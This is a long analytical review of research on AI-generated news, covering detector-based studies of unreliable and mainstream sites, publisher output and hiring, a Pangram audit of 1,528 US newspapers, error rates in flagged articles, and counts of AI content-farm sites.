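Human publications that would match the search are easy to find. Lewis (2023), in *Interview with a Chatbot*, printed a conversation with ChatGPT in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, and ChatGPT's first answer contains the words "as an AI language model". In an April 2023 blog post titled *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that searching Twitter for the phrase revealed hundreds of bot accounts. The phrase is good evidence on Twitter,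 because a bot that posts its own refusal message clearly has nobody checking it, but in a newspaper it may appear only because the newspaper covers AI.

Press coverage quoting ChatGPT's error messages would have produced the same curve, with almost nothing before December 2022 and a steep rise afterwards. Somebody would have to read the 570 articles to tell which ones quote an error message and which ones include it by accident. The search also misses AI-generated articles that never contained an error message or whose editors removed it, so the actual number of AI-generated articles could be higher or lower than 570.

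### Volume

Across all 3,074 sites, the study's detector flagged 12,984 of 1,213,983 articles in January 2022 and 25,561 of 1,439,812 in May 2023. The monthly total rose by 225,829 articles. Flagged articles rose by 12,577, roughly 6% of that increase, and unflagged articles rose by about 213,000.

Correcting for missed articles changes this share only slightly. If the detector's sensitivity was 63.9% and its false positive rate was between zero and 1%, the growth in AI-generated articles equals 7% to 9% of the total growth. Sensitivity would have to be below 6% for AI-generated articles to account for all of the growth. The AI-generated articles are not necessarily all additional, because some probably replaced ones that a person would have written.

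The total is an unreliable measure of growth. The collection averages about 966,000 articles a month, so the first and last months were both unusually large, and the fourteen months between them averaged about 915,000. In the early version, which ended a month sooner, Hanley and Durumeric counted 1,272,491 articles in January 2022 and 1,064,353 in March 2023, a fall of 16%. Whether volume rose or fell therefore depends on which month ends the comparison. Some of the variation may come from the software that collected the articles, for example if sites blocked it or changed their layout.

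Neither version shows the large increase in volume expected from the cost argument. However, the period includes only the first five months after ChatGPT's release, and the list could not include new sites.

### Sharing on Reddit

In an appendix, Hanley and Durumeric examine whether people shared and discussed the flagged articles on the forum site Reddit. They collected posts linking to 254,302 articles from the sites in their study, published between January 2022 and March 2023. The detector had flagged 3,428 of the articles from mainstream sites and 209 of those from unreliable sites.

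Flagged mainstream articles appeared in 4.1 posts a day at the start and 7.3 at the end, while their share of all posts linking to mainstream articles rose only from 1.26% to 1.43%. Daily comments on these posts rose from about 330 to 3,134, but the share of comments that went to flagged articles fell by 1.57 points, so comments on other articles must have grown even faster. Over half of the flagged articles came from two forums, nofilternews and autotldr. Autotldr shares its name with a Reddit bot that summarises articles, so people may not have chosen to share some of these stories.

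The numbers for unreliable sites are tiny, and the paper reports them inconsistently. It gives the flagged share of posts as 2.50% in February 2022 and 1.67% in March 2023, a fall of a third, but calls the change a relative increase of 6.39%. Posts rose from 0.4 to 0.5 a day, and comments from 9.6 to 13.7.

Comparing articles within the same site is more informative. On mainstream sites, flagged articles received an average of 5.8 fewer comments than human-written articles from the same site. On unreliable sites, they received 5.6 fewer. Comments are only a rough measure of readership, but this result fits the demand-limit argument because the additional articles did not attract a proportional share of attention.

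The early version, which flagged many more articles, had seemed to show the opposite. The share of Reddit posts going to flagged articles from unreliable sites rose from 5.0% to 9.2%, and daily comments on them rose by 631%. Its abstract presented greater interaction with AI-generated news as a main finding. Under the stricter threshold, most of that increase disappeared, and the Reddit analysis became an appendix.

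### New sites and false articles

Hanley and Durumeric chose their sites from existing lists and followed the same ones throughout. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the addition of new sites cannot change the average. But it also excludes new sites from the study, so a site launched in February 2023 and filled with ChatGPT's output would not appear in the data.

The omission of new sites matters because generative AI should make it easier to start a site as well as to expand one. In the early version, Hanley and Durumeric argued that new sites would be small and so have little effect on the analysis. That may be true of readership, but the study found the largest changes among small sites, and each site counts equally in its averages. The total increase in AI-generated news was therefore probably larger than the study could measure. The labels were also fixed, so if somebody bought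 an old mainstream site and turned it into an AI content farm, it would still count as mainstream.

Hanley and Durumeric measured how much of the text looked machine-written but did not check whether the flagged articles were true. Unreliable sites also publish accurate articles, and the study cites error-filled AI-generated ones at CNET, a reputable technology site. The number of false articles could even have fallen if owners of unreliable sites replaced invented stories with AI-generated horoscopes and celebrity gossip.

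### Later studies

Later research supports the finding that small outlets adopted language models faster than large ones. *Echoes of Automation* examined about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. The share of opinion articles flagged as AI-generated first rose noticeably in the last quarter of 2022. From 2020–2022 to 2023–2024, that share increased about tenfold in local newspapers, almost ninefold in college newspapers, and much less in major outlets.

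These ratios have the same weakness as the 474% figure. The study had 2,475 local opinion pieces from the earlier period, so a flagged share of 0.2% would be about five articles. It also found that some of the flagged radio and broadcast items were weather forecasts and subscription adverts written from templates, which is direct evidence that detectors also flag older automation.

A lower false positive rate would make relative changes more trustworthy. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, the detector Pangram labelled 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022 (0.10%) as AI-generated or mixed. That is about a ninth of the share that Hanley and Durumeric's detector flagged on mainstream sites in January 2022, although opinion columns contain fewer market reports and other templated text than news pages do.

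*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) applies an interrupted time series to measures of headline style on news sites around the world, looking for lasting changes after the releases of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Because this method doesn't use AI detectors, it avoids their false positives, but headline styles can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

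There is less evidence for languages other than English. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used a detector trained on Turkish news to examine 300 articles per year from 2023 to 2026, drawn from a pro-government, a centrist and a pro-opposition outlet. It estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised about 2.5% of them, with no steady upward trend. That is seven or eight articles a year, and a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would flag as many even if none contained AI-generated text. The sample also has no articles from before ChatGPT for comparison.

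None of these studies compares unreliable sites with mainstream ones before and after November 2022, so Hanley and Durumeric's study is still the only evidence that unreliable sites increased their use of AI-generated text faster.

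## Whether large newspapers published more text after ChatGPT

An increase in the AI-generated share of articles doesn't show that publishers put out more articles. Hanley and Durumeric also counted articles, but whether their total rose or fell depended on the month in which the comparison ended. In a study posted in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, Zhao and Berman measured output at large publishers without trying to detect AI text. They conclude that these publishers did not produce more text after ChatGPT's release. The publishers instead added interactive features and advertising technology to their pages, and their hiring of writers and editors held up better than their other hiring.

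### The sites and the data

The study covers 30 news sites, which receive 69% of the visits to the 500 largest publishers in a panel run by Comscore, a company that measures web traffic. Only eight are newspapers, including the New York Times, the Guardian and the Daily Mail, though Zhao and Berman use the term for all 30. The others include broadcasters such as CNN and the BBC, news agencies, and sports and entertainment sites, the latter including TMZ and Screen Rant. Most have a reputation to protect, although the Daily Mail is on Hanley and Durumeric's list of unreliable sites.

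Zhao and Berman had no complete record of what each site published, so they used three indirect sources. The HTTP Archive loads millions of web pages every month and stores their code, which let them count the tags that mark parts of a page, such as articles, images, buttons and advertising scripts. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. They took from it the number of new addresses recorded on the sites each year, separating text pages from images. They got monthly job postings from Revelio, a company that collects employment data.

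### From tag counts to an estimate

Web pages change for many reasons unrelated to AI, so Zhao and Berman compared the news sites with the 100 most visited retail sites. Their difference-in-differences model has this form:

log(tag count) = site's usual level + month's common level + β × (news site after November 2022)

The first term removes permanent differences between sites, and the second removes changes that affect news and retail sites alike. β is the extra change on news sites. Because the model uses logarithms, the percentage effect is exp(β) − 1.

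For interactive elements, β is 0.519, which means a 68.1% increase on news sites relative to retail sites, not 68.1% growth on news sites themselves. If retail sites went from 100 interactive elements to 110, news sites would have to go from 100 to about 185 to produce this estimate. If retail sites fell to 90, news sites would need to reach only 151.

| Part of the page | Change relative to retail sites | Adjusted p-value |
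|---|---|---|
| All elements | −23% | 0.266 |
| Layout and framework | +70% | 0.032 |
| Article and section tags | −31% | 0.073 |
| Images and video | +41% | 0.105 |
| Buttons, forms and other interactive elements | +68% | 0.032 |
| Advertising and targeting | +50% | 0.032 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Zhao and Berman adjusted their p-values upwards because testing six outcomes at once makes a chance finding more likely. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the increases in layout, interactive elements and advertising are statistically significant. The fall in article tags is not significant, but it is still evidence against a large increase, because its unadjusted p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −53% to just below zero.

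The increase in images and video isn't significant either, because retail sites added them at a similar rate. Zhao and Berman's conclusion that publishers moved towards "richer" content therefore depends mostly on the interactive elements and the Wayback Machine counts, in which new image addresses rose substantially while new text addresses fell moderately.

### Hiring

If publishers were replacing journalists with language models, they should have cut back on hiring journalists. Zhao and Berman compared job postings for editorial and content roles, such as writers and editors, with postings for all other roles at the same publishers before and after November 2022. Editorial and content postings rose by 7.6 per publisher per month relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.3).

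Hiring in general slowed after the pandemic, and the estimate reflects a more gradual decline in editorial postings than in other postings, not an increase. Part of the estimate may also come from measuring changes in the number of postings instead of percentage changes. Suppose a publisher advertises 10 editorial jobs and 40 others a month, then cuts both by a quarter. It loses 2.5 editorial postings and 10 others, so the method shows a relative gain of 7.5 editorial postings even though the publisher cut both categories by the same proportion.

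The editorial share of all postings avoids this problem. It did not fall after ChatGPT's release, and in some periods it rose, so the postings are no evidence that publishers were replacing writers with software. They are weaker evidence about output, because the same number of journalists could use a language model to write more articles.

### What tags and addresses can miss

Tag counts are a poor measure of how much a site publishes. HTTP Archive's *Methodology* (2022) says that the project tested only home pages until it added secondary pages that year, and that a home page may not represent the rest of the site. A home page has room for a limited number of stories, however many the newsroom publishes. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, counted an average of 1,490 new stories a day on the Daily Mail's website during one September week. If the site doubled that number,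 each story might spend half as long on the home page, and the number of article tags would stay the same.

The count of article tags can also fall when the news hasn't changed. A developer who redesigns a page may replace article tags with general-purpose containers, which look identical to the reader. Zhao and Berman found fewer article tags and many more layout elements, which is what such redesigns would produce. If their data include the secondary pages, the measure also changed only months before ChatGPT's release. That change affected retail sites too, but it cancels out only if secondary pages differ from home pages in the same way on news and retail sites.

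The number of addresses is a better proxy, since a new article usually gets its own address. But it doesn't match the number of articles exactly, because a live blog can carry a hundred updates at one address and one article can appear at several. Neither measure counts words, so neither would show if a newspaper used a language model to make its articles longer.

The number of addresses also depends on how thoroughly the Internet Archive searches a site. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Archive's speed and capacity grew significantly up to 2021, which produced more addresses in later years. If that growth continued after 2021, it would have raised the newspapers' counts, making the moderate fall in text addresses more convincing.

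Archive coverage of individual outlets is less steady, however. Hallak (2025), in *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic and English News Stories*, looked for 1,432 English-language stories from Arab news outlets in public web archives and found 58% of them, though the percentage fluctuated from year to year. At 58% coverage, an outlet with 100,000 articles would have 58,000 archived addresses. If it published 10% more the next year and coverage slipped to 52%, the count would fall to 57,200. If it doubled its output, the count would fall only if coverage dropped below 29%. The address counts are therefore reasonable evidence against a very large increase in text at these publishers, but they could easily miss an increase of 10%.

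Extending the series past 2024 would be difficult. According to a Nieman Lab count reported by Gizmodo, the number of Wayback Machine copies of 100 major news sites' home pages fell from 1.2 million between January and mid-May 2025 to 148,628 between mid-May and October. The director of the Wayback Machine confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down.

Publishers have also begun to block the Internet Archive because, it says, they fear that AI companies will use it to copy their articles. Sites owned by Gannett, the publisher of USA Today, began blocking it in 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking the archive's crawler, the program that collects its copies, according to Fortune (2026). USA Today is one of Zhao and Berman's 30 sites, so a later count could show its output falling sharply when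 only the archiving had stopped.

### Are shops a fair comparison?

The estimates from page structure assume that news and retail pages would have changed at the same rate without generative AI. This is especially doubtful for advertising. Most news sites sell advertising space, while shops mainly sell goods, so any change in the advertising market after November 2022 would affect the two groups differently and look like an effect of ChatGPT. Retailers can also use language models, and if they added text to their pages this way, such as product descriptions, the comparison would understate any increase in text on news sites.

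Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers expanded advertising to recover revenue as their traffic changed, but the timing does not fit well. They find no clear fall in visits to news sites until August 2024, when traffic dropped about 13% relative to retail sites, and the study's main window closes in May 2024, before the drop. Publishers may have acted in anticipation, but they may also have added the advertising for reasons unrelated to AI.

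The window also leaves little time for output to change, because it ends eighteen months after ChatGPT's release and a large newsroom may need much of that time to agree on rules and adapt its publishing software. The yearly address counts include too few data points after the release to distinguish a change in trend from ordinary variation.

Even a perfect count of articles at these 30 publishers would not settle the disagreement between the cost argument and the demand-limit argument, because under both, large publishers are the least likely to mass-produce text. Zhao and Berman's result is evidence against the idea that cheap text leads everyone to publish more, but it offers little evidence about publishers that risk nothing by doing so.

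### Incentives after the study

Publishers' incentives have changed since ChatGPT's release, partly because of their own decisions. At about 80% of the sites in the study, publishers at some point asked an OpenAI crawler not to visit, using robots.txt, a file that lists the programs they want to keep out. In the revised version of the study, traffic at large publishers fell by about 7% after such blocks. The first version put the decline at 23% in one set of traffic data and 14% in another. The lower estimate is the clearest change between the versions, and it greatly weakens the case that blocking does publishers much harm. Both versions conclude that publishers did not increase their text output.

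A 7% loss of readers matters only for articles that barely pay for themselves, but search traffic has fallen by more. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Chatbots sent more readers but still accounted for less than 1% of referrals. Total page views across the publishers Chartbeat measures fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which is within the normal range.

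When visits fall, every article earns less, but AI-generated articles can become relatively more attractive. In the earlier invented example, a $20 article broke even at 4,000 views and a $5 one at 1,000. If both once drew 5,000 views, all from search, a 34% fall would leave each with 3,300, so the $20 article would lose money and the $5 article would still make a profit. A publisher could respond by cutting its output, or by replacing its writers with AI and continuing to publish. Data that end in May 2024 cannot show which choice publishers made.

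### Small and unreliable publishers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable before-and-after measure of output for small or unreliable news publishers as a group. Studies that include small newspapers, such as *Echoes of Automation* and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, report the share of articles that a detector flags as AI-generated, not changes in output. Researchers have examined output at individual sites, but these cannot represent the whole group. The prediction that lower writing costs would increase the volume of low-quality news therefore remains largely untested among the publishers to which it best applies.

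Research on academic publishing shows that large increases are conceivable and that studies can easily overstate them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. After authors apparently began using AI, their output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN, three preprint sites that cover different fields.

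Kusumegi and colleagues inferred AI use from the text, and Renault and colleagues (cited in the same paper) question the result for that reason. If researchers count as adopters from the first paper that a detector flags, those whose output is already rising are more likely to be counted, because they write more papers that could be flagged. In simulations where AI had no effect, Renault and colleagues found similar increases in output after "adoption".

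A study of small news sites would have the same problem if it used a detector to decide when each site adopted a language model. A site that publishes 2,000 articles a month is more likely to have one flagged than a site that publishes 20, and this is most likely to happen in a month of unusually high output. Zhao and Berman avoid this by using the same date for every publisher, but they cannot tell which publishers used AI. A better design would count articles from sites' news feeds, as Press Gazette did, starting well before adoption. It would date adoption using evidence other than the text, such as a publisher's announcement or leaked records.

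## AI-written articles in 1,528 American newspapers in 2025

Jenna Russell and colleagues posted *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran each one through the AI detector Pangram. Most of the articles came from small newspapers, which Zhao and Berman's comparison left out. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning partly AI-generated, for a total of 9.1%, or about 17,000 articles.

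| Articles | AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Print circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |

The audit's main sample has nothing from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much the share of AI-written articles has grown. Hanley and Durumeric flagged 1.39% of articles on mainstream sites in the spring of 2023, but they used a different detector on a different mix of sites, so the gap between their figure and the audit's doesn't measure growth. The audit doesn't measure volume either.

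### The detector and its maker

Four of the audit's eight authors, including two founders, work for Pangram Labs, the company that makes the detector, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review profile, identifies Max Spero as the chief executive and Bradley Emi as the chief technology officer. It also reports that the company raised $9 million in July 2026 and has deals with the newsletter platform Substack and with NewsGuard. Pangram promotes the 9% finding on its website in *Is AI Writing the News?*. The company benefits from alarm about AI-written news, though a reputation for false accusations would hurt its business. This conflict of interest is a reason to give more weight to outsiders' accuracy tests than to the company's own.

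The company's main technique, which Emi and Spero (2024) call "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors", repeatedly retrains the detector on its errors. After a first round of training, the company searches very large collections of human writing for texts that the detector mistakes for AI. A language model then writes a similar text for each one, and the detector trains on both so that it learns to tell them apart. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, reports false positive rates of 0.001% for news and 0.23% for recipes, both measured by the company itself.

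Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declare no conflict of interest, tested Pangram independently in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 300 news articles from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Pangram missed at most one of the 300 articles from each model. Its false positive rate on news was 0.08%, which corresponds to one mistake in 1,200 checks, the total there would be if it scored the 300 original articles once for each model. With so few articles, a true rate of 1% would not be surprising. Jabarian and Imas also chose the threshold for news that worked best on these same articles, which inflates the detector's measured accuracy.

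Even so, false positives cannot explain the main result. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, the corrected share would still be about 8.2%. False positives matter more for the low figures, such as the 1.7% at large papers, and for judging individual articles. About one flag in a hundred would be wrong at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about one in ten at a rate of 1%.

AI-written articles that Pangram misses make the audit's estimate too low. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the version of Pangram available in June 2026 on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, it missed 10% of their passages, or 6% if a "mixed" verdict counts as a catch, as it does in the newspaper audit. The test included no news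 articles, but AI-written news may also be harder to detect when a reporter gives the chatbot old stories to imitate.

Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human-written and 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. Counting only articles that both detectors labeled AI-generated would lower the AI-generated share from 5.2% to about 4.1%. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and Pangram does not, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two detectors that use the same method.

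### Which newspapers and which subjects

The gap between large and small papers is narrower when each paper counts equally. The shares of 1.7% for large papers and 9.3% for small ones are based on article counts, so papers that publish more have more influence on them. When Russell and colleagues calculated the share for each paper and averaged those, the 24 larger papers came to 5.0% and the 750 smaller ones to 8.5%, a ratio of less than two instead of more than five. A minority of small papers with very heavy use raises the average for their group, while many of the others have little or none, and the median smaller paper has only 2.9%. The difference between large and small papers is therefore statistically significant in a test that compares averages (p = 0.032) but not in one that compares ranks (p = 0.634). The circulation figures are also limited, because they exist for only half of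 the newspapers, date mostly from 2019 and count printed copies.

AI use varies widely by owner. Maryland Today puts the rate at 20.9% for Boone Newsmedia's papers and 13.4% for those of Advance Publications, the owner of Cleveland.com and PennLive. The rate was below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post. Of the two heaviest users, Advance relies on AI for weather, where the detector flagged 81% of articles, while Boone's papers had high rates on many subjects, including 67.7% in science and technology and 55.7% in lifestyle. A small paper's use of AI may therefore depend more on a decision at its parent company than on its size.

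Chains also share articles, so the 186,507 articles counted are less informative than the same number of separate articles would be. Among the duplicates, 404 articles list "Advance Local Weather Alerts" as the author. Of the exact copies, 3.1% were AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of articles that closely resembled another but did not match it exactly. The higher rate among near copies is consistent with some papers using a model to reword stories that other outlets have already published.

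Weather is also the topic where Pangram's results are hardest to trust, because forecasts can come from templates and Emi advises against using the detector on template-based text. Some of the flags are certainly correct, since Oregon Live, an Advance site, tells readers that generative AI drafted its forecasts. At other papers, Pangram might also flag forecasts produced from a 2015 template as AI-generated.

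Russell and colleagues checked the detector for bias between subjects using opinion articles from 2022, when hardly anyone used language models to write them. The flagged share did not differ significantly by subject that year, but it did in 2025. However, only five of the 2022 articles were flagged, so the test had little chance of finding a difference. The low count does show that false positives on opinion pages were rare on every subject. The check did not cover weather forecasts, which opinion pages don't print.

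### Spanish-language news and the translation check

About 5% of the articles were in languages other than English, four-fifths of them in Spanish. The detector flagged 31.0% of the non-English articles, compared with 8.0% of the English ones. This may be because bilingual papers translate their English stories by machine and the detector misclassifies the translations as AI writing.

To test this, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles, 100 with each label, into 12 languages and ran the detector again. When translation changed the result, it usually hid AI use. In Spanish, 32 of the 200 flagged articles were no longer flagged, while only 4 of the 100 human-written articles were flagged after translation. That number rose to 10 in Vietnamese and 28 in Japanese, which hardly appears in the newspaper sample. So even if every Spanish article were a machine translation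 of a human-written original, translation would account for only about 4 of the 31 percentage points.

This holds for GPT-4.1 and may not hold for other translation software. The open version of Pangram also did badly on bilingual web pages when Visokay and colleagues tested it, which is another reason for caution. The commercial version should do much better, and the company reports a false positive rate of 0.10% or less in the languages concerned. Running the commercial version on articles from the same Spanish-language papers in 2021 would test that rate directly, but the audit did not include those articles.

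If the difference is real, it is relevant to the argument that extra supply matters most where there is little other news. But the detector would flag both an invented story and an AI-translated council report that gives Spanish speakers accurate news they would otherwise lack.

### What "mixed" covers

A mixed label can apply both to a reporter's draft that a chatbot polished and to a story that a chatbot mostly wrote from notes. The AI-generated text may also come from someone other than the reporter. For example, the detector labelled a Calexico Chronicle article human-written, although it contains a statement about a school grant that looks AI-generated and probably came from the person quoted. A longer statement of that kind could lead the detector to label an article mixed even if the reporter used no AI.

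The label "AI-generated" is open to dispute, because writers whose columns get the same detection score can give very different accounts of how they used AI. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a Washington Post column by the provost of Dartmouth College that Pangram scored as 100% AI. The provost replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. In the same month, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, whose Wall Street Journal column also scored 100%, readily confirmed that he writes everything with AI.

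Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles from 200 newspapers and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI under conditions, and 186 had no policy that the researchers could find. The other two, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, a student paper, banned AI. Either may have broken its own rule, but even a very accurate detector would be expected to produce a couple of false positives among 200 flagged articles.

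Sampling one article per newspaper probably understates how common disclosure is across all flagged articles, because a chain that labels its AI-drafted forecasts publishes many of them. Undisclosed use is also not always a lapse, since few people would expect a newspaper to disclose that software had corrected its grammar. For a mixed article, nobody outside the newsroom can tell whether the software did more than that.

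### Errors in the articles

Unlike most studies of AI-generated news, the audit checked whether the articles were accurate. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found factual errors, which they call hallucinations, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, so they report that AI-generated articles are 8.2 times as likely to contain them.

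The checks in these examples covered dates, figures and quotations. The Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the year a government programme expires, while an outside source gave 2027. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News article about a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript. The Advocate-Messenger, in an article about its own history, said that it printed five days a week when it printed two. An LA Sentinel article put the share of adult women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, at 52% instead of 19%. The sentence containing that figure begins "We know that" and reads like a quotation. If a speaker said it, the reporter failed to correct a false claim, but a model did not invent it.

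With 100 articles in each group, the ratio is imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 20. A gap of 36 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it is unclear how much of it AI caused, because the paper describes no matching of the two groups by subject or newspaper. AI-generated articles come disproportionately from small papers with few editors, which may make more mistakes whoever does the writing. The subjects also differ, and an article full of dates and figures has more room for error than a personal profile. A reviewer who knows that a detector has flagged an article may also look harder for errors, so the comparison is fair only if the labels were hidden. A better test would pair articles on the same subject from the same newspaper and have people check them without knowing which were AI-generated.

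Taken at face value, the two error rates allow a rough estimate of how much AI use adds to the share of inaccurate articles. AI-generated articles with errors would make up 2.1% of the sample (41% of 5.2%), and human-written articles with errors 4.5% (5% of 90.9%). If people had written the AI-generated articles at their usual error rate, the 2.1% would be 0.3%. On these assumptions, AI use raised the share of inaccurate articles by nearly two percentage points, from roughly 5%. This is probably an upper estimate for the wholly AI-generated articles, given the differences between the groups, and it excludes mixed articles, which the review did not cover.

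Wrong dates and reworded quotations are misinformation but not disinformation if nobody intended to deceive. A Turkish case in *From Perceptions To Evidence* shows how such errors get into print. In January 2026, a newspaper published a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players who had left the club. When the study's author asked ChatGPT for a line-up, it gave almost the same names. Since nobody gains from misleading fans about a line-up, the most likely explanation is that someone asked a chatbot for it and did not check the outdated answer.

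The audit did check quotations of more than 50 words for one sign of fabrication, AI-written wording. Of the flagged articles with such a quotation, 76.1% had at least one that the detector classified as human-written. Russell and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the stories use authentic material. But the detector assesses only a quotation's wording, so it cannot confirm that the person said it, and the Suncoast News article shows why that matters.

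### Opinion pages and ten reporters, before and after

Two smaller collections in the audit include articles from before ChatGPT's release. The first has 44,803 opinion articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. The share labelled AI-generated or mixed rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, an increase of about 3.3 percentage points, or 25-fold by the audit's calculation. The share rose at all three papers, reaching 4.3% at the Post, 3.4% at the Journal and 2.6% at the Times in 2025.

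In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles in the same papers, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio was about ten at the Post and under two at the Times. Most of the difference comes from guest writers, such as politicians, executives and scientists, who submit finished pieces. Among the regular columnists that Russell and colleagues examined, the flagged share was below 0.5%. The detector labelled nearly nine in ten of the flagged opinion pieces mixed. Over the three years, it labelled only about 50 of the 44,803 articles fully AI-generated.

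A year later, Albergotti ran the same detector on 310 guest pieces that the three papers had published in the previous month. It classified ten as AI-generated and another 40 as partly AI-generated, or 16% altogether. The earlier figure of 4.6% also covered staff columnists, who hardly use AI, which explains part of the difference.

The second collection follows ten reporters, nine of them with at least a decade of experience. The detector flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. The same people wrote the earlier and later articles, so a naturally machine-like style cannot explain the rise. These percentages are a poor guide to reporters in general, because Russell and colleagues chose people who already had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. The average also depends heavily on one reporter, who covers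 national politics and civil rights and wrote 519 of the 887 flagged articles in 2025. Without that reporter, the share would be 23%. A local sports reporter had 3 flagged articles out of 130. None of the ten disclosed using AI.

The later articles also tend to be vaguer. A 2023 report by one of the ten covers what a park district's board discussed at its meeting on 4 October. A 2025 report by the same person describes a city council as "putting a spotlight on" its workforce. These are selected examples, but *Echoes of Automation*, the study of news from 2020 to 2024 by Ansari and colleagues, found a similar pattern. In about 600 opinion paragraphs, those classed as AI-generated named an average of 5.3 people, nationalities and groups, compared with 6.6 in those classed as human-written. The study used the paragraphs that GPTZero classified with the most confidence, so the difference may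 partly reflect how that detector works. Still, fewer names usually means less reporting, which is closer to low-quality news than to false news.

### Why other studies give different numbers

Ansari and colleagues found that the share of opinion articles flagged as AI-generated rose about tenfold in local newspapers and much less in major ones. This seems to conflict with the 25-fold rise at three of the country's largest papers, but the two studies counted different things. Ansari and colleagues counted only articles that at least two of three detectors classed as wholly AI-generated, which excludes most of what Pangram found on the national opinion pages. They also stopped collecting articles in November 2024, whereas 267 of the roughly 430 opinion articles that the newspaper audit flagged date from 2025.

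The local result rests on 1,352 opinion articles from 2023 and 2024 in seven newspapers, from the Aspen Times to the Philadelphia Inquirer, so one prolific columnist who started using ChatGPT could change it noticeably. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The first rise in the study came in the last quarter of 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only the final month of that quarter, so any effect would have to come from a few weeks of articles.

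The Turkish study's estimate of 2.5% is lower than the American 9.1%, and its detector is the main reason to doubt it. Its author, Ozancan Ozdemir, trained a classifier on articles from 2021 and on ChatGPT's rewrites of them, which were meant to keep the facts, the length and the newspaper's style. On held-out articles, the classifier scored about 97% on both precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and sensitivity. The test had equal numbers of human and AI articles, so these scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. That is more than the 2.5% Ozdemir found, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence slightly below zero.

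The true figure could also be well above 2.5%. The classifier was trained on text from one recent version of ChatGPT given one set of instructions, so it may miss text from other models or from the ChatGPT of 2023. The three outlets are among the most visited in Turkey, so the 1.7% at large American newspapers is a fairer comparison than the 9.1% at all American newspapers.

The three studies also differ in what they count. A human-written story that ChatGPT had revised throughout would count in the Turkish study, and in the American audit if enough of the wording had changed. Ansari and colleagues would exclude it unless two detectors classified it as entirely machine-written.

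## News sites written mostly by AI, their number and their income

The studies above covered established newspapers or fixed lists of sites, so they could not include the new sites that the cost argument predicts. Two organisations, NewsGuard and the French online publication Next, have searched for sites filled with AI-generated text. Both have found thousands, but their counts depend heavily on how thoroughly each searched.

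### NewsGuard's count

In its first count, published in May 2023, NewsGuard identified 49 sites in seven languages that seemed to be mostly or entirely AI-generated. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* explains that analysts searched the web for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then ran text-classification software on the sites they found. Some of these sites published articles containing text that identified the writer as an AI, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*.

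The count of news sites written mostly by AI was 150 when NewsGuard opened an online tracker, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*, and about 250 in June 2023. By 22 February 2024 it was 713, according to The Guardian (Nigeria). Two posts on the blog beSpacific, both titled *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, quote later versions of the tracker, with 794 and 957 sites. On 12 March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced a total of 3,006, more than double the figure a year earlier, and put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. The newest figure, 3,749, comes from *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), published in July.

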